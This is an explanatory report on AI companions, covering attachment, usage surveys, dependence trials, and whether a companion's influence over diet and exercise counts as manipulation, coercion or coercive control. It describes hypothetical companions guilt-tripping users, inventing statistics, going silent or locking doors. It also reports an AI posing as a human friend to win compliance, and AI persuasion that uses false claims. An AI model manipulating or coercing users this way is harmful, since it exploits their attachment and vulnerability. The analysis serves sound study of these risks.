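# AI companions that use a person's attachment to influence or control them, including their diet, movement and health

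## What is an AI companion, and why do people become attached to one?

An AI companion is an AI system that keeps a person company, whatever else the person uses it for. Millions of people now talk to one through an app or a home device, and some become attached to it roughly as they would to a friend or a pet. Many also ask it what to eat, how to exercise and whether a medicine is safe. People who are attached may be more willing to follow its advice, which would give the companion, or the company behind it, some influence over their bodies and daily routines.

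*New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI* (Yang, 2026) describes an ordinary user, Chen Xiulan, a 78-year-old retired teacher in Changchun, north-east China. Every day for two years, she has talked to a smart speaker that her daughter gave her for her birthday, asking about the weather and what to wear. She takes harder questions to an AI assistant on her phone, such as whether she can eat sweet potatoes for breakfast with diabetes and whether it is safe to take her blood pressure medication with cold medicine. Chen's memory is poor and her children cannot always be with her, and she likes that the AI never loses patience when she repeats a question. Yang reports no harm to her, but someone who forgets what she asked yesterday would find it hard to notice if today's answer about her medication was wrong.

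In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) define an AI companion as any AI system that provides companionship to a human, regardless of what its designer intended or whether the human also uses it for practical reasons. The system only has to seem caring to the human, and they take no position on whether it benefits from the relationship. The speaker and the phone assistant can therefore be companions even if their makers didn't intend them to be. ChatGPT is also a companion to someone who confides in it, but not to someone who only uses it for spreadsheets.

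A companion device is a physical product that lets an AI companion sense its user or act in their surroundings. The main kinds on sale are speakers, watches, pendants, talking toys and dolls, and household robots. The company Curio, for example, makes stuffed animals that talk to children as young as three using a language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults conducted in February, found that 37% already had a smartwatch and 35% had a smart speaker. Most of them presumably use these devices to count steps and play music, so the figures are better evidence of how far companion devices could spread than of their current use.

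### Attachment, and the urge to give care

Attachment is an emotional bond in which a person seeks closeness and comfort from a particular figure and feels distress at losing it. The psychologist John Bowlby developed attachment theory to explain the bond between infants and their caregivers, and later researchers extended it to adults, pets and even objects. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, a Harvard Business School working paper, De Freitas (2026) argues that users of AI companions show all four markers that psychologists use to recognise attachment.

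People stay close to those they are attached to. In an interview study of 14 users of Replika, a companion app, some left it open while they worked, and others made it part of their lunch or bedtime routine. People also suffer when separated from an attachment figure. After Replika's owner removed a feature for erotic role-play, users posted sadder messages on Reddit and described their companion's personality as lost. Replika users also expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology they were asked about, though less than a pet. The other two markers of attachment are going to the figure for comfort in distress (a "safe haven") and drawing enough confidence from it to try things elsewhere (a "secure base"). The evidence for a secure base is thin, as De Freitas concedes, and includes a 2025 survey in which 18% of American teenagers said they used companions to practise social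 interactions.

De Freitas attributes the strength of the bond to a combination of features that no other target of attachment has, and calls the companion a "hyper attachment object" for this reason. A companion replies, appears to empathise, approves, does not judge and is there at any hour, whereas a celebrity does not answer, a pet cannot discuss your day, and a friend is sometimes busy or critical. The term seems a little strong given his own data, in which the companion ranks below a pet for mourning, and below close family but above close friends for closeness. Those ratings also come from active Replika users, who chose a relationship product and stayed with it. ChatGPT users surveyed by the same researchers ranked the assistant below every human relationship, so using a chatbot does not by itself create a bond this strong.

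Besides seeking comfort, people have an urge to look after something that appears to need care. De Freitas treats this caregiving response as a separate psychological system that companions can trigger. It takes very little to trigger it. Knox and colleagues recall that children were upset when their Tamagotchis died of neglect, though these pocket-sized digital pets of the 1990s could not hold a conversation. AI companions can also express needs in words. One woman in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), an interview study of companion users, had a companion that constantly asked her to reassure him of her love, and she did. A Replika user whom Knox and colleagues quote from about 2022 knew that his companion was a program but still worried about what would become of her if he could no longer talk to her. The questionnaire in *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) has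 separate items for feeling guilty about neglecting the AI and for wanting to comfort it.

The two urges keep people using a companion in different ways. Someone who stops gives up a source of comfort, and if the companion has seemed hurt or lonely, they also have to leave something that appears to need them. Companion apps already use this by appealing to users as they try to leave. De Freitas also predicts that feeling responsible for a companion draws people away from human company more than the comfort does. Testing this hypothesis would require a study that measured the two feelings separately.

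Emotional dependence is a further step, in which a person relies on a companion so much that being without it is distressing or the reliance crowds out other support. Not all researchers use the term this way. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of transcripts of people talking to companions, uses it for any turning to the AI for comfort, which is much milder. The study also distinguishes trust in a companion's personal advice from deference, where the user lets it settle an emotional question, such as whether they are "overthinking" a worry about a relationship. Distress about losing the companion appeared in only two transcripts (2.8%), but it came up 27 times in those two.

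### How many people use one

Survey estimates of AI companion use range from 4% of American adults to 72% of American teenagers. Much of the spread comes from differences in whom the surveys ask and what they count as use. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) reports that 49% of the adults surveyed used chatbots at all, 10% used them for emotional support or advice, and 4% used them for companionship. Among adults under 30, 20% used them for emotional support or advice and 7% for companionship.

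*The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey that Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center ran in May, counts 27% of American adults online as users of AI companions. The count is generous because it includes anyone who had used a chatbot in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including amusement. Two thirds of the group had used AI for entertainment, while 20% had turned to it when lonely. That 20% is about 5% of adult internet users, which is close to Pew's figure for companionship.

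Two surveys of young people found higher figures. In 2025, the non-profit Common Sense Media surveyed 1,060 American teenagers. De Freitas notes that 72% had used an AI companion at least once; 52% used one at least a few times a month. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries and found that 33% had used AI as a companion. Among those with an AI companion, almost half of the Australians rated the relationship as high in quality, compared with 12% of the Poles.

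Strong attachment is much less common than use. In the Elon survey's broad group, 31% called their AI a friend. If they could no longer discuss personal matters with it, 24% would miss it a lot and 36% would not miss it at all. If missing it a lot is a rough sign of attachment, about one in fifteen adult internet users is attached. Emotional dependence is probably rarer, since people can miss something a lot and still manage well without it.

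A fifth of the adults in Pew's survey used chatbots for diet and fitness information, five times the share who used them for company. In the Elon group, 67% had asked for advice on health, fitness or lifestyle, and 46% had "complete" or "a lot" of trust in the information and advice they got from AI. Most people who get advice on food and exercise from a chatbot are therefore not attached to it, though they may become attached later.

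### Two experiments on how attachment forms

Surveys cannot show whether companions cause attachment or whether people prone to attachment seek them out. Two large randomised trials, each lasting about four weeks, have examined this question.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a joint study by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined three forms of the chatbot with three kinds of conversation. The chatbot used text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice. The conversations were open-ended, or followed a daily prompt on a personal or a non-personal topic.

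With time spent held constant, both voices produced slightly less dependence than text did, with regression coefficients of −0.11 for the engaging voice and −0.07 for the neutral one. Personal conversations went with a little less dependence and a little more loneliness than open-ended ones. All of these effects were small. The clearest pattern was that people who chose to talk for longer each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable with other people.

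That pattern has had a lot of attention, but the trial's randomisation does not establish its cause. Fang and colleagues assigned the chatbot and the topic, while participants chose how long to talk, and lonely people may simply talk longer. Participants also began with little dependence, averaging 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week, and talked for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, so the trial mostly describes light users who were never much attached.

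In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how much relationship-seeking behaviour the AI showed, such as expressing emotion, claiming life experiences and showing investment in the user. Fang and colleagues had only partly varied this. Kirk and colleagues used a steering vector, which is a direction in the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to each word) that corresponds to this behaviour. Adding the vector to the activations makes the model warmer, and subtracting it makes the model colder and more formal. A multiplier, λ, sets the dose, which is how much of the vector is added or subtracted. The researchers made five versions of the open model Llama-3.1-70B, from λ = −1 to λ = +1, with the unaltered model at zero.

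They then had 2,028 British adults talk to one of these versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They randomly chose which version each person talked to, whether the conversations were about emotional matters or UK policy, and whether the model remembered earlier chats. A separate group of 1,506 had a single conversation and came back a month later.

Relationship-seeking versions (λ above zero) raised every measure of attachment compared with relationship-avoiding ones. On scales from 0 to 100, sadness when conversations ended was 6 points higher, and the feeling of being understood was 10 points higher. Reliance, which includes acting on the AI's advice, rose by less than 3 points. People also liked the relationship-seeking versions more at first, rating them 11 points more engaging, but this lead shrank to 4 points by the twentieth session, while sadness at parting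 grew over the month. Psychologists call this a separation of "wanting" from "liking", and it is one of the signs they look for in addiction. Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less. They estimate one additional such case for every 23 people who talk to a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, and one for every 11 when the conversations are also emotional.

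Attachment increased with the model's warmth up to λ = 0.5 but was weaker at the maximum, where the model's displays of feeling seem to have put people off. The researchers also scored 100 existing models for the same behaviour and placed the median model released in 2025 at about λ = 0.28, in the range where more warmth still increased attachment.

Much of the growth in sadness came in the final week, when participants knew they were about to lose the AI, so it may partly be a reaction to the end of the study. Emotional topics raised reliance by 8.6 points, about three times the effect of the model's manner, but the comparison was with talk about UK policy, which gives people little personal advice to act on. The choice of comparison may also explain why this trial found more reliance from emotional conversation while Fang and colleagues found less dependence from personal topics, since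 their comparison group could talk about anything, including personal troubles. Kirk and colleagues have the better evidence on whether a warmer manner deepens attachment, because they varied only the model's warmth, by degrees, and kept everything else about it the same. They found a real but modest effect over a month of short chats.

### What companions do for loneliness

AI companions do relieve loneliness, at least for a while. In experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness more than watching YouTube, writing a journal or doing nothing, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. The benefit continued through a week of daily use but did not grow from day to day. The main reason seems to be that people felt heard. In a separate six-week study, college students who had a companion app designed for wellness improved in emotional and general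 well-being compared with students without it. In the Elon survey, 77% of users said they often or sometimes felt better after talking to AI, and 16% said they felt worse.

The evidence of benefit is weaker over longer periods. Kirk and colleagues' participants showed no measurable gain in emotional or social health after four weeks with a relationship-seeking model, although their mood rose briefly after each conversation. Participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial became very slightly less lonely on average, but the trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could account for the change. Yang mentions a two-year Finnish study of nearly 2,000 chatbot users that linked long-term use to more anxiety and depression, even as companions eased loneliness. Gallup found more loneliness among young people with AI companions but could not tell whether the loneliness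 or the companion came first.

Human company may also help more than an AI companion. In one experiment that De Freitas reviews, daily texting with a randomly chosen human peer reduced loneliness more than daily texting with a chatbot, though the human pairs had met briefly beforehand and it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. But someone like Chen, whose children have their own lives, may not have anyone to text with every day. The alternative to the speaker is often no conversation at all, and in short-term experiments companions do better than that.

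## When does a companion's influence become manipulation, coercion or control?

Suppose a woman called Ruth lives alone and talks every day to a companion on her phone. Its makers have set it up to get her to take a walk each afternoon. It could send a reminder she asked for, give her a good reason to go, make up a statistic, tell her it was sad without her, refuse to talk until she goes, or lock her out of her home until she has done her steps. The walk is the same each time and is probably good for her, so what makes some of these methods wrong must be how they get her to take it.

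### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion openly influences a person through reasons or appeals they can weigh, and may include incentives, but leaves the choice to them. Manipulation bypasses a person's judgement or exploits a weakness in it, often without their noticing. Some philosophers think it always goes unnoticed. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence on someone's decisions. The manipulator interferes with how the person decides, so that they act without understanding why.

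The reminder is the easy case because Ruth set it up, knows why it appears and can ignore it. It is a nudge, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's term for a way of presenting a choice that predictably changes what people do without removing any option or significantly changing their economic incentives. Susser and colleagues object only to nudges that are hidden and exploit a vulnerability.

A message such as "It's dry until four, and you slept better after yesterday's walk" is persuasion if it is true and has no hidden purpose. If Ruth later learned that a coffee chain was paying the companion's makers to send people past its shops, she would have good reason to feel manipulated by the same message. Susser and colleagues give the similar example of graphic warnings on cigarette packets. People understand roughly what the pictures are for, but they would feel manipulated if they learned that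 the alcohol lobby had paid for the pictures in order to turn smokers into drinkers. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which tests an interface for exposing manipulative chatbots, includes a hidden purpose in its definition of AI manipulation, in which the system covertly steers the user towards an objective the user cannot see.

If the companion tells Ruth that nine in ten people her age have already been out today, and it made up the figure, it is deceiving her, which is manipulation on nearly every account. A true figure could be manipulative too. Minnesota once told its residents that 90% of them paid their taxes, hoping to shame the rest into paying, and Susser and colleagues think this was plausibly manipulative if the message concealed its purpose.

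Philosophers disagree about whether a fairly obvious guilt trip is manipulation, such as a companion saying "You skipped our walk yesterday and I was sad without you." Susser and colleagues hold that someone who knows she is being made to feel guilty has not been manipulated. If she can resist but doesn't, she has acted on a bad reason, and if she cannot resist, she has been coerced. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) says that people commonly call guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure manipulation, even though they are hard to miss.

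Robert Noggle's account, first set out in 1996, explains the guilt trip better. He defined manipulation as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. For instance, a belief should be true and an emotion should suit the situation. Guilt over leaving an app alone for an afternoon does not suit the situation, so on this account the message is manipulative whether or not Ruth sees through it. In 2025, Noggle extended the idea to pressure, arguing that all manipulation works by inducing a mistake. The mistake can be a faulty belief or emotion, or a choice against the person's better judgement.

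Noggle's account suits companions because knowing that a companion is a program gives people little protection from its influence. The Replika user who worried about what would happen to his companion knew it was a program. The hidden-influence view may also cover Ruth's case, since Susser and colleagues include influences that undermine assumptions people can usually rely on. When a friend says he was sad, we assume he says so because he was. The companion may have produced the sentence because similar sentences get people off the sofa. Ruth can recognize the appeal to her guilt without knowing where it came from.

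In *Reaching the last mile?*, Marsfeldt, Kasl and colleagues (2026) try to define when influence becomes manipulation for a chatbot that helps people recover from a stroke at home. They set out six principles and illustrate each with an acceptable nudge and a manipulation.

| Principle | Acceptable nudge | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Respect autonomy | Asks whether the user wants to start their hand exercises now or later | Warns that their recovery will fail unless they start now |
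| Be transparent | Explains that the exercises are due under the rehabilitation plan | Tells them to exercise now, without explanation |
| Be truthful | Says that answering today's questionnaire will help to track recovery | Claims that 90% of similar patients never skip their exercise |
| Keep claims in proportion | Says that medication supports recovery | Promises that medication will prevent another stroke |
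| Consider vulnerabilities | Suggests a shorter session if the user is tired | Says that skipping exercises means failing their family |
| Follow the user's goals | Mentions their goal of walking daily and asks if they want to go now | Tells them they should be walking 10,000 steps a day and to get going |

The table would be useful to a designer, but its last column mixes manipulation with rudeness. The invented 90% is a deception, and the line about failing one's family is a guilt trip of the kind Noggle describes. An order to walk 10,000 steps is only bossy, because the user can see what the chatbot wants them to do and can ignore it. Marsfeldt and colleagues present the whole column as grounds for exclusion under the EU's AI Act. By their own summary, though, the ban covers subliminal techniques, deception and the exploitation of vulnerabilities, and only where these materially distort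 behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm. Telling someone to exercise without saying why would rarely meet those conditions.

### Threats, locked doors and silence

Coercion influences a person through a threat that leaves her no acceptable alternative to complying. It relies on her understanding her situation well enough to give in, so it doesn't interfere with her judgement.

Suppose Ruth steps outside to collect a parcel, and the companion keeps the front door locked until her watch has counted 3,000 steps. Robert Nozick, whose 1969 essay began the modern debate, distinguished threats from offers by comparing a proposal with a baseline, roughly the normal and expected course of events. A proposal is a threat if refusing it leaves the person worse off than the baseline, and an offer if accepting it leaves her better off. Ruth's front door normally opens for her, so this is a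 threat. Unless a neighbour has a spare key, she also has no acceptable alternative to walking, so the companion has coerced her. If the companion had simply locked her in the house, it would have used plain force, because she would have had nothing to decide.

The makers might reply that the lock is for Ruth's own good. That would make it paternalism, which Gerald Dworkin defined in a 1972 essay as interference with a person's liberty justified by that person's own welfare or interests. The term describes the reason for interfering, whatever the method. Critics accuse governments that use nudges of paternalism, for example, even though a nudge leaves every option open. Good intentions may count in the makers' favour, but the lock still restricts Ruth.

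A companion's threat that "I won't talk to you until you go" is harder to classify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a threat to withdraw friendship "emotional blackmail", and it is a standard example for philosophers who think of manipulation as pressure short of coercion. One of the earliest accounts of this kind, by Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, describes a patient who takes a drug because the doctor will be upset otherwise. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is the best choice and could refuse it, but finds refusing awkward. A companion that stops talking puts the user under much the same pressure.

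Whether it is also coercion depends partly on what Ruth can expect from a product. The case against calling it coercion starts with Harry Frankfurt's objection to Nozick. The lecture handout *Coercion* (2026) explains that a merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than before, but is making them a poorer offer rather than a threat. A company that used to provide affection for a subscription, and now requires a walk as well, could argue that it is doing the same. Nozick also held that employers who act within their rights do not coerce their workers, even when the alternative to a low-paid job is starving. By that reasoning, the company is not coercing Ruth if it has the right to change its product. She can also close the app and download another.

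The case for calling it coercion rests on other baselines. *Coercive wage offers* (Zimmerman, 1981) argued against Nozick's appeal to the employer's rights. Alan Wertheimer's 1987 book on coercion discussed three tests for setting a baseline: what usually happens, what the person expects, and what she is morally entitled to. If the companion has answered Ruth every day for two years, silence makes her worse off by the first two tests. The third test depends on what she was sold, and a subscription to a companion that is "always there for you" gives her some claim to an answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* points out that Wertheimer accepted that several baselines can be useful, and that the choice depends on what is at issue. For example, a dispute over a refund would depend on what Ruth was entitled to, but a doctor asking why she went walking in a heatwave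 would want to know what she was afraid of losing.

The comparison with the merchant also leaves out Ruth's attachment. A merchant normally states the price before the customer depends on the goods, but Ruth hears of the new condition after two years of daily conversation. A human friend who stops talking to her may be hurt or need time alone, and has every right to take it. There is no good reason to think a chatbot needs a break from her, so the silence is there only for its effect on her.

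Even if the silence is a threat, it coerces Ruth only if she cannot reasonably put up with it. Susser and colleagues note that this differs from person to person, since the threat of dismissal is easier to bear for someone with other job prospects. Most users would lose little if their companion went quiet for an afternoon, and for them the message is manipulation through pressure. For someone who depends emotionally on the companion and has nobody else to talk to, the message could well be coercion. The company would have a fair idea from its usage records which users those are.

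### Coercive control

Coercive control is a sustained pattern of domination over another person's daily life, including food, sleep, movement and contact with others. The sociologist Evan Stark developed the idea in *Coercive Control* (2007), a book about men who abuse their partners. He argued that police and courts looked for separate assaults and so missed what many women found worst. Their partners regulated how they dressed, cooked and spent their time, cut them off from other people and used intimidation to enforce the rules. Stark saw this as a crime against liberty. Many of the rules seem trivial on their own, which is partly why outsiders overlook them.

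The Serious Crime Act 2015 made controlling or coercive behaviour in an intimate or family relationship a crime in England and Wales. The offender must have behaved this way repeatedly or continuously towards someone they are personally connected to, and must have known, or ought to have known, that it would have a serious effect on the victim. An effect is serious if the victim fears violence on at least two occasions, or suffers alarm or distress that substantially disrupts their usual daily activities. Examples in the government's statutory guidance include monitoring how someone spends their time, controlling where they go, whom they see, what they wear or eat and when they sleep, and keeping them from medical help.

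By this standard, one locked door is not coercive control. Suppose, however, that the companion also checks Ruth's breakfast, sets her bedtime, asks where she has been and sulks whenever she has lunch with her sister. If she comes to plan her days around avoiding its displeasure, she is living under something close to what Stark described, even if every message was affectionate. The offence itself would not cover the companion, because it applies to people who are or have been partners, or who are relatives. It could cover a husband who used the companion to run his wife's life. (The laws that apply to companies are a separate matter.)

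A person has a defence to the offence if they believed they were acting in the other person's best interests and their behaviour was reasonable in the circumstances, unless they made the victim fear violence. Official guidance gives the example of someone caring for a mentally ill spouse, who may have to keep the spouse at home or make them take their medication. The same acts can therefore be care or abuse, depending on the circumstances. A companion that manages someone's medicine would raise the same difficulty, and a claim that it was for the person's own good would not be enough unless the behaviour was also reasonable.

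### Can a system manipulate without intending to?

An offender who ought to have known the effect of his behaviour can be guilty of coercive control without having meant any harm. Many philosophers think manipulation requires intent. Susser and colleagues hold that a hidden influence is manipulation only if someone intended it to be hidden. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, notes that Noggle's definition also depends on what the influencer intends. If these accounts are right and a chatbot has no intentions, Ruth's companion can be a manipulator's tool but cannot manipulate her by itself. Other philosophers require less. Marcia Baron thinks it is enough to have an aim and be reckless about how one achieves it. Michael Klenk considers manipulation a kind of negligence, in which the influencer doesn't care whether their method shows the other person any real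 reason to act.

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) examine what counts as manipulation by AI systems whose designers did not intend them to manipulate anyone. They sort existing definitions of manipulation by four criteria: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to do something if doing it increases the reward it receives in training. Carroll and colleagues suggest finding incentives by drawing a diagram of causes. For example, Ruth's companion might receive reward when she walks. If a sad message makes her feel guilty, and guilt makes her walk, then her guilt lies on a path from the companion's action to its reward, so the companion has an incentive to make her feel guilty. It may never act on that incentive, because it might have had too little training or found another way to get the reward.

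Intent is meant to identify the systems that reliably act on their incentives. A system has intent in this sense if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. Carroll and colleagues stress that this is not a claim that it has a mind. One test they discuss, from Kenton and colleagues, is whether a system would behave differently if its actions had different effects. Engineers could retrain Ruth's companion in a setting where guilt never gets anyone out of the house. If it stopped saying it was sad and switched to flattery or invented statistics, they could reasonably say that it had been using sadness to get her to go out. If it still said it was sad just as often, it would more likely be repeating a phrase from the novels and web pages it was trained on.

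Covertness is the degree to which someone is unaware of how a system is trying to change her. It is hard to measure, because asking Ruth whether the app made her feel guilty may prompt her to say yes, and the designers may not understand the app's strategy either. Carroll and colleagues think that covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. In their view, someone who knows about an influence has been persuaded if she accepts it and coerced if she doesn't. This division seems incomplete, because Ruth might recognise the guilt trip, resent it and go for the walk anyway, without anyone having threatened her. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), a paper on how the law should define AI manipulation, is more cautious and treats covertness as a good proxy for manipulation, though one that sometimes backfires.

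The last criterion, harm, fits this example badly. On one common definition, an action harms Ruth if she would have been better off overall without it, and she is probably better off for having walked. But a definition that ignored harm and counted every intentional influence would also include a program that orders maths exercises so that pupils learn faster, since its purpose is to change what they believe.

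Carroll and colleagues do not combine the criteria into a definition, and they think each one has problems. But by their version of intent, a system could manipulate someone even if no human meant it to and the system has nothing like a human intention. The effect on Ruth is the same whether or not anyone intended it. Human intention matters more in deciding whom to blame, and Carroll and colleagues insist that designers remain responsible for what their systems do.

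Susser and colleagues offer a more practical test. Strictly speaking, someone has been manipulated only if the attempt worked, and it is very hard to show why a particular woman went for a walk. They therefore focus on "manipulative practices", strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. A company that sends the same sad message to thousands of users can measure its effect on them, so it would find it hard to claim that it didn't know what that effect was.

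### When the user chose the goal

Ruth may have installed the companion because she wants to lose weight, but at four o'clock she wants to stay on the sofa. In a 1971 essay on free will, Frankfurt called a want like this a first-order desire, and a want about one's own wants a second-order desire. Ruth also has a second-order desire to be someone who would rather go out.

Knox and colleagues use the distinction to criticise products that give people whatever they want at the moment, which they compare to handing a cigarette to someone who craves one but wants to quit. They list this as one possible cause of harmful traits in companions. Some pushing is part of what Ruth asked for, because a companion that let her off every afternoon would please her at the time but wouldn't help her over the year.

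Susser and colleagues don't think that serving her second-order want justifies manipulating her. In their example, you love martinis but worry about gaining weight, and you agree that you shouldn't spend the evening drinking. Without telling you, your friends post articles about the calories in alcohol where you are likely to see them, and you decide not to drink. You made a better decision by your own standards, but you would feel manipulated if you found out what your friends had done.

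The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a case with much more at stake. A woman has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her into staying away. Most people would probably say that the friend did the right thing, but that honest help would have been better if it was possible. This suggests that manipulating someone towards a goal they chose is still somewhat wrong, but that a serious enough danger can outweigh the wrong. A missed walk is not that dangerous, and the companion has honest methods available, such as reminding Ruth what she said she wanted and asking whether she still wants it.

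Ruth's consent would be a better defence of the companion's tactics than her goal. Carroll and colleagues accept that people can meaningfully consent to being influenced, and suggest asking users beforehand how they want a system to affect them and afterwards whether they approve of the change. If Ruth had told the companion to nag her and make her feel guilty, its tactics would no longer be hidden, and she could tell it to stop. Invented statistics are harder to consent to, because a figure she knows may be made up will not persuade her. Her approval afterwards is weaker evidence than her consent beforehand, since a companion that can change her habits may also be able to change what she thinks of its methods.

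A person's goal can itself be a symptom of illness. Marsfeldt and colleagues point out that ordinary advice to exercise and eat healthily can be wrong for a person with anorexia. If Ruth had an eating disorder, the wish to be thinner might be the most settled of her second-order wants. A companion that helped her lose weight could then make her more ill, even if it was honest with her and she fully consented.

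## Do people do what a companion asks because they are attached to it?

Ruth's companion can affect her health only if she does something differently because of it. She might be fond of it and believe it when it says an afternoon walk will help her sleep, but still spend the afternoon on the sofa. Researchers measure feelings, opinions and behavior separately. They use questionnaires to find out whether people like or trust a chatbot, ask for their opinions before and after a conversation, and record what they do. Controlling someone's diet or movements means changing what they do, so evidence about feelings and opinions can only indirectly support the worry that companions have this control.

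In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people argue with a chatbot about opinions they already held, and recorded separately how persuasive they found it and whether their opinions changed. One participant thought the chatbot's points were "quite valid" but did not change their mind, having felt strongly about the topic beforehand. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work in which an AI's effect on attitudes did not predict its effect on behaviour. Conversations packed with information, which are good at changing opinions, were less good at getting people to take political action.

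### A week of friendship, then a request

An experiment on fraud comes close to testing whether people do what a companion asks because they are attached to it. In a romance-baiting scam, someone befriends or courts the victim by text for weeks or months, then steers them into a fake cryptocurrency investment. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI could befriend people as well as a human could, and whether people would then do what it asked.

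Twenty-two volunteers, most of them from a university, chatted on WhatsApp with two partners for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. They believed both partners were people. One was a university employee with six hours' training. The other was an AI agent built from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which made small typing errors, paused before replying and went offline at night. Both followed a week-long plan based on scammers' playbooks, though the conversations stayed platonic. On the last day, each partner tried to get the volunteer to install a harmless app.

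The AI succeeded with 46% of the volunteers and the human partners with 18%. The volunteers also trusted the AI more, most clearly in emotional trust and the feeling of connection, and less clearly in how reliable they found their partner. After learning that the partner was an AI, one volunteer wrote, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real." The volunteers sent the AI between 70% and 80% of all their messages.

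People more often obeyed the partner they felt closer to, as the attachment theory predicts. But the study had only 22 volunteers, and about ten installed the AI's app while about four installed the human's. Every volunteer dealt with both partners, so a proper test has to compare the number who obeyed only the AI with the number who obeyed only the human, which the percentages do not show. The difference would be significant at the usual 5% level (p ≈ 0.03) only if all four people who installed the human's app also installed the AI's.

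The partners also recommended different apps under different pretexts. The AI suggested a productivity app and the humans suggested a puzzle, and some people would install the first but not the second whoever suggested it. Even with identical apps, the experiment could not have isolated the effect of attachment, because the AI and the humans differed in many other ways, and the AI may have been better at wording the request.

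Unlike these volunteers, companion users generally know they are talking to software. How much this matters is unclear. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, but learning that a friend does not exist is a much greater shock than reading a label.

The scams themselves involve much larger requests. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in them, many of whom had been trafficked. In one division of about 300 staff, 87% worked on finding victims and winning their trust, and senior staff took over only to ask for money. Victims often lost tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. The syndicates would be unlikely to spend weeks on each victim if a request from a stranger worked as well. However, their workers also drop anyone who seems sceptical or slow to warm to them. Victims also see invented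 profits and can often withdraw real money at first. They probably pay partly because they are attached, but greed and misplaced confidence in the investment must also be reasons.

### Compliance without a bond

People can also do what an AI asks when they have just met it. In the last of their four experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had 2,888 people hold a text conversation that typically lasted about ten minutes. Some talked to Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers had instructed to raise money for Save the Children by explaining what a donation achieves. Others talked to one of 18 professional canvassers from a British firm that had spent seven years fundraising for the same charity. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. Everyone could then give away any part of a real £1 bonus.

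Compared with the control group, people who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more on average, and people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more. The AI was more than three times as effective, but that ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The gap between the AI and the canvassers is more certain, at roughly 11 to 18 pence.

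Ten minutes is not long enough to become attached to anyone, so this experiment shows that a chatbot can persuade people who are not attached to it. This makes it harder to tell whether attached users do what a companion asks because of their attachment. If Ruth goes for a walk because her companion of two years suggested it, she might have gone just as readily for a chatbot she had first used that afternoon.

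Much of this skill seems to come from the amount of information an AI can supply. In the same researchers' experiments on political opinions, the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers had it write as briefly and slowly as elite human debaters, it made about 12, and its advantage over the debaters disappeared. False claims were associated with about as much persuasion as true ones, and people mostly couldn't tell which persuaders were making things up. A companion with the same skill could talk someone into a bad diet without relying on their affection for it. Warmth may have contributed to the donations, though, because people found the AI more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers.

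The effects also faded. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much they donated. The AI's effect on opinions shrank from 12.9 points on a 100-point scale to 1.9 over five to ten months. A companion could renew its influence every day, but Hackenburg and colleagues say that researchers still need to test whether repeated conversations sustain or compound such effects. They also point out that messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective, citing a study in which people texted their friends to get them to vote. At least between humans, a relationship seems to make a request more effective.

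Earlier experiments with robots found that people would follow a machine they had reason to distrust. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Robinette and colleagues simulated a fire with artificial smoke and an alarm. All 26 participants followed a guide robot, although half had seen it guide people badly a few minutes earlier. In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (2015), Salem and colleagues had a home robot make odd requests, such as asking a visitor to pour orange juice into a pot plant. People who had seen the robot malfunction rated it less trustworthy but were about as likely to do what it asked. Perhaps participants assumed that the experimenters had made sure nothing bad could happen. Someone at home with a branded health device might assume the same of its manufacturer.

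### When feelings change but donations do not

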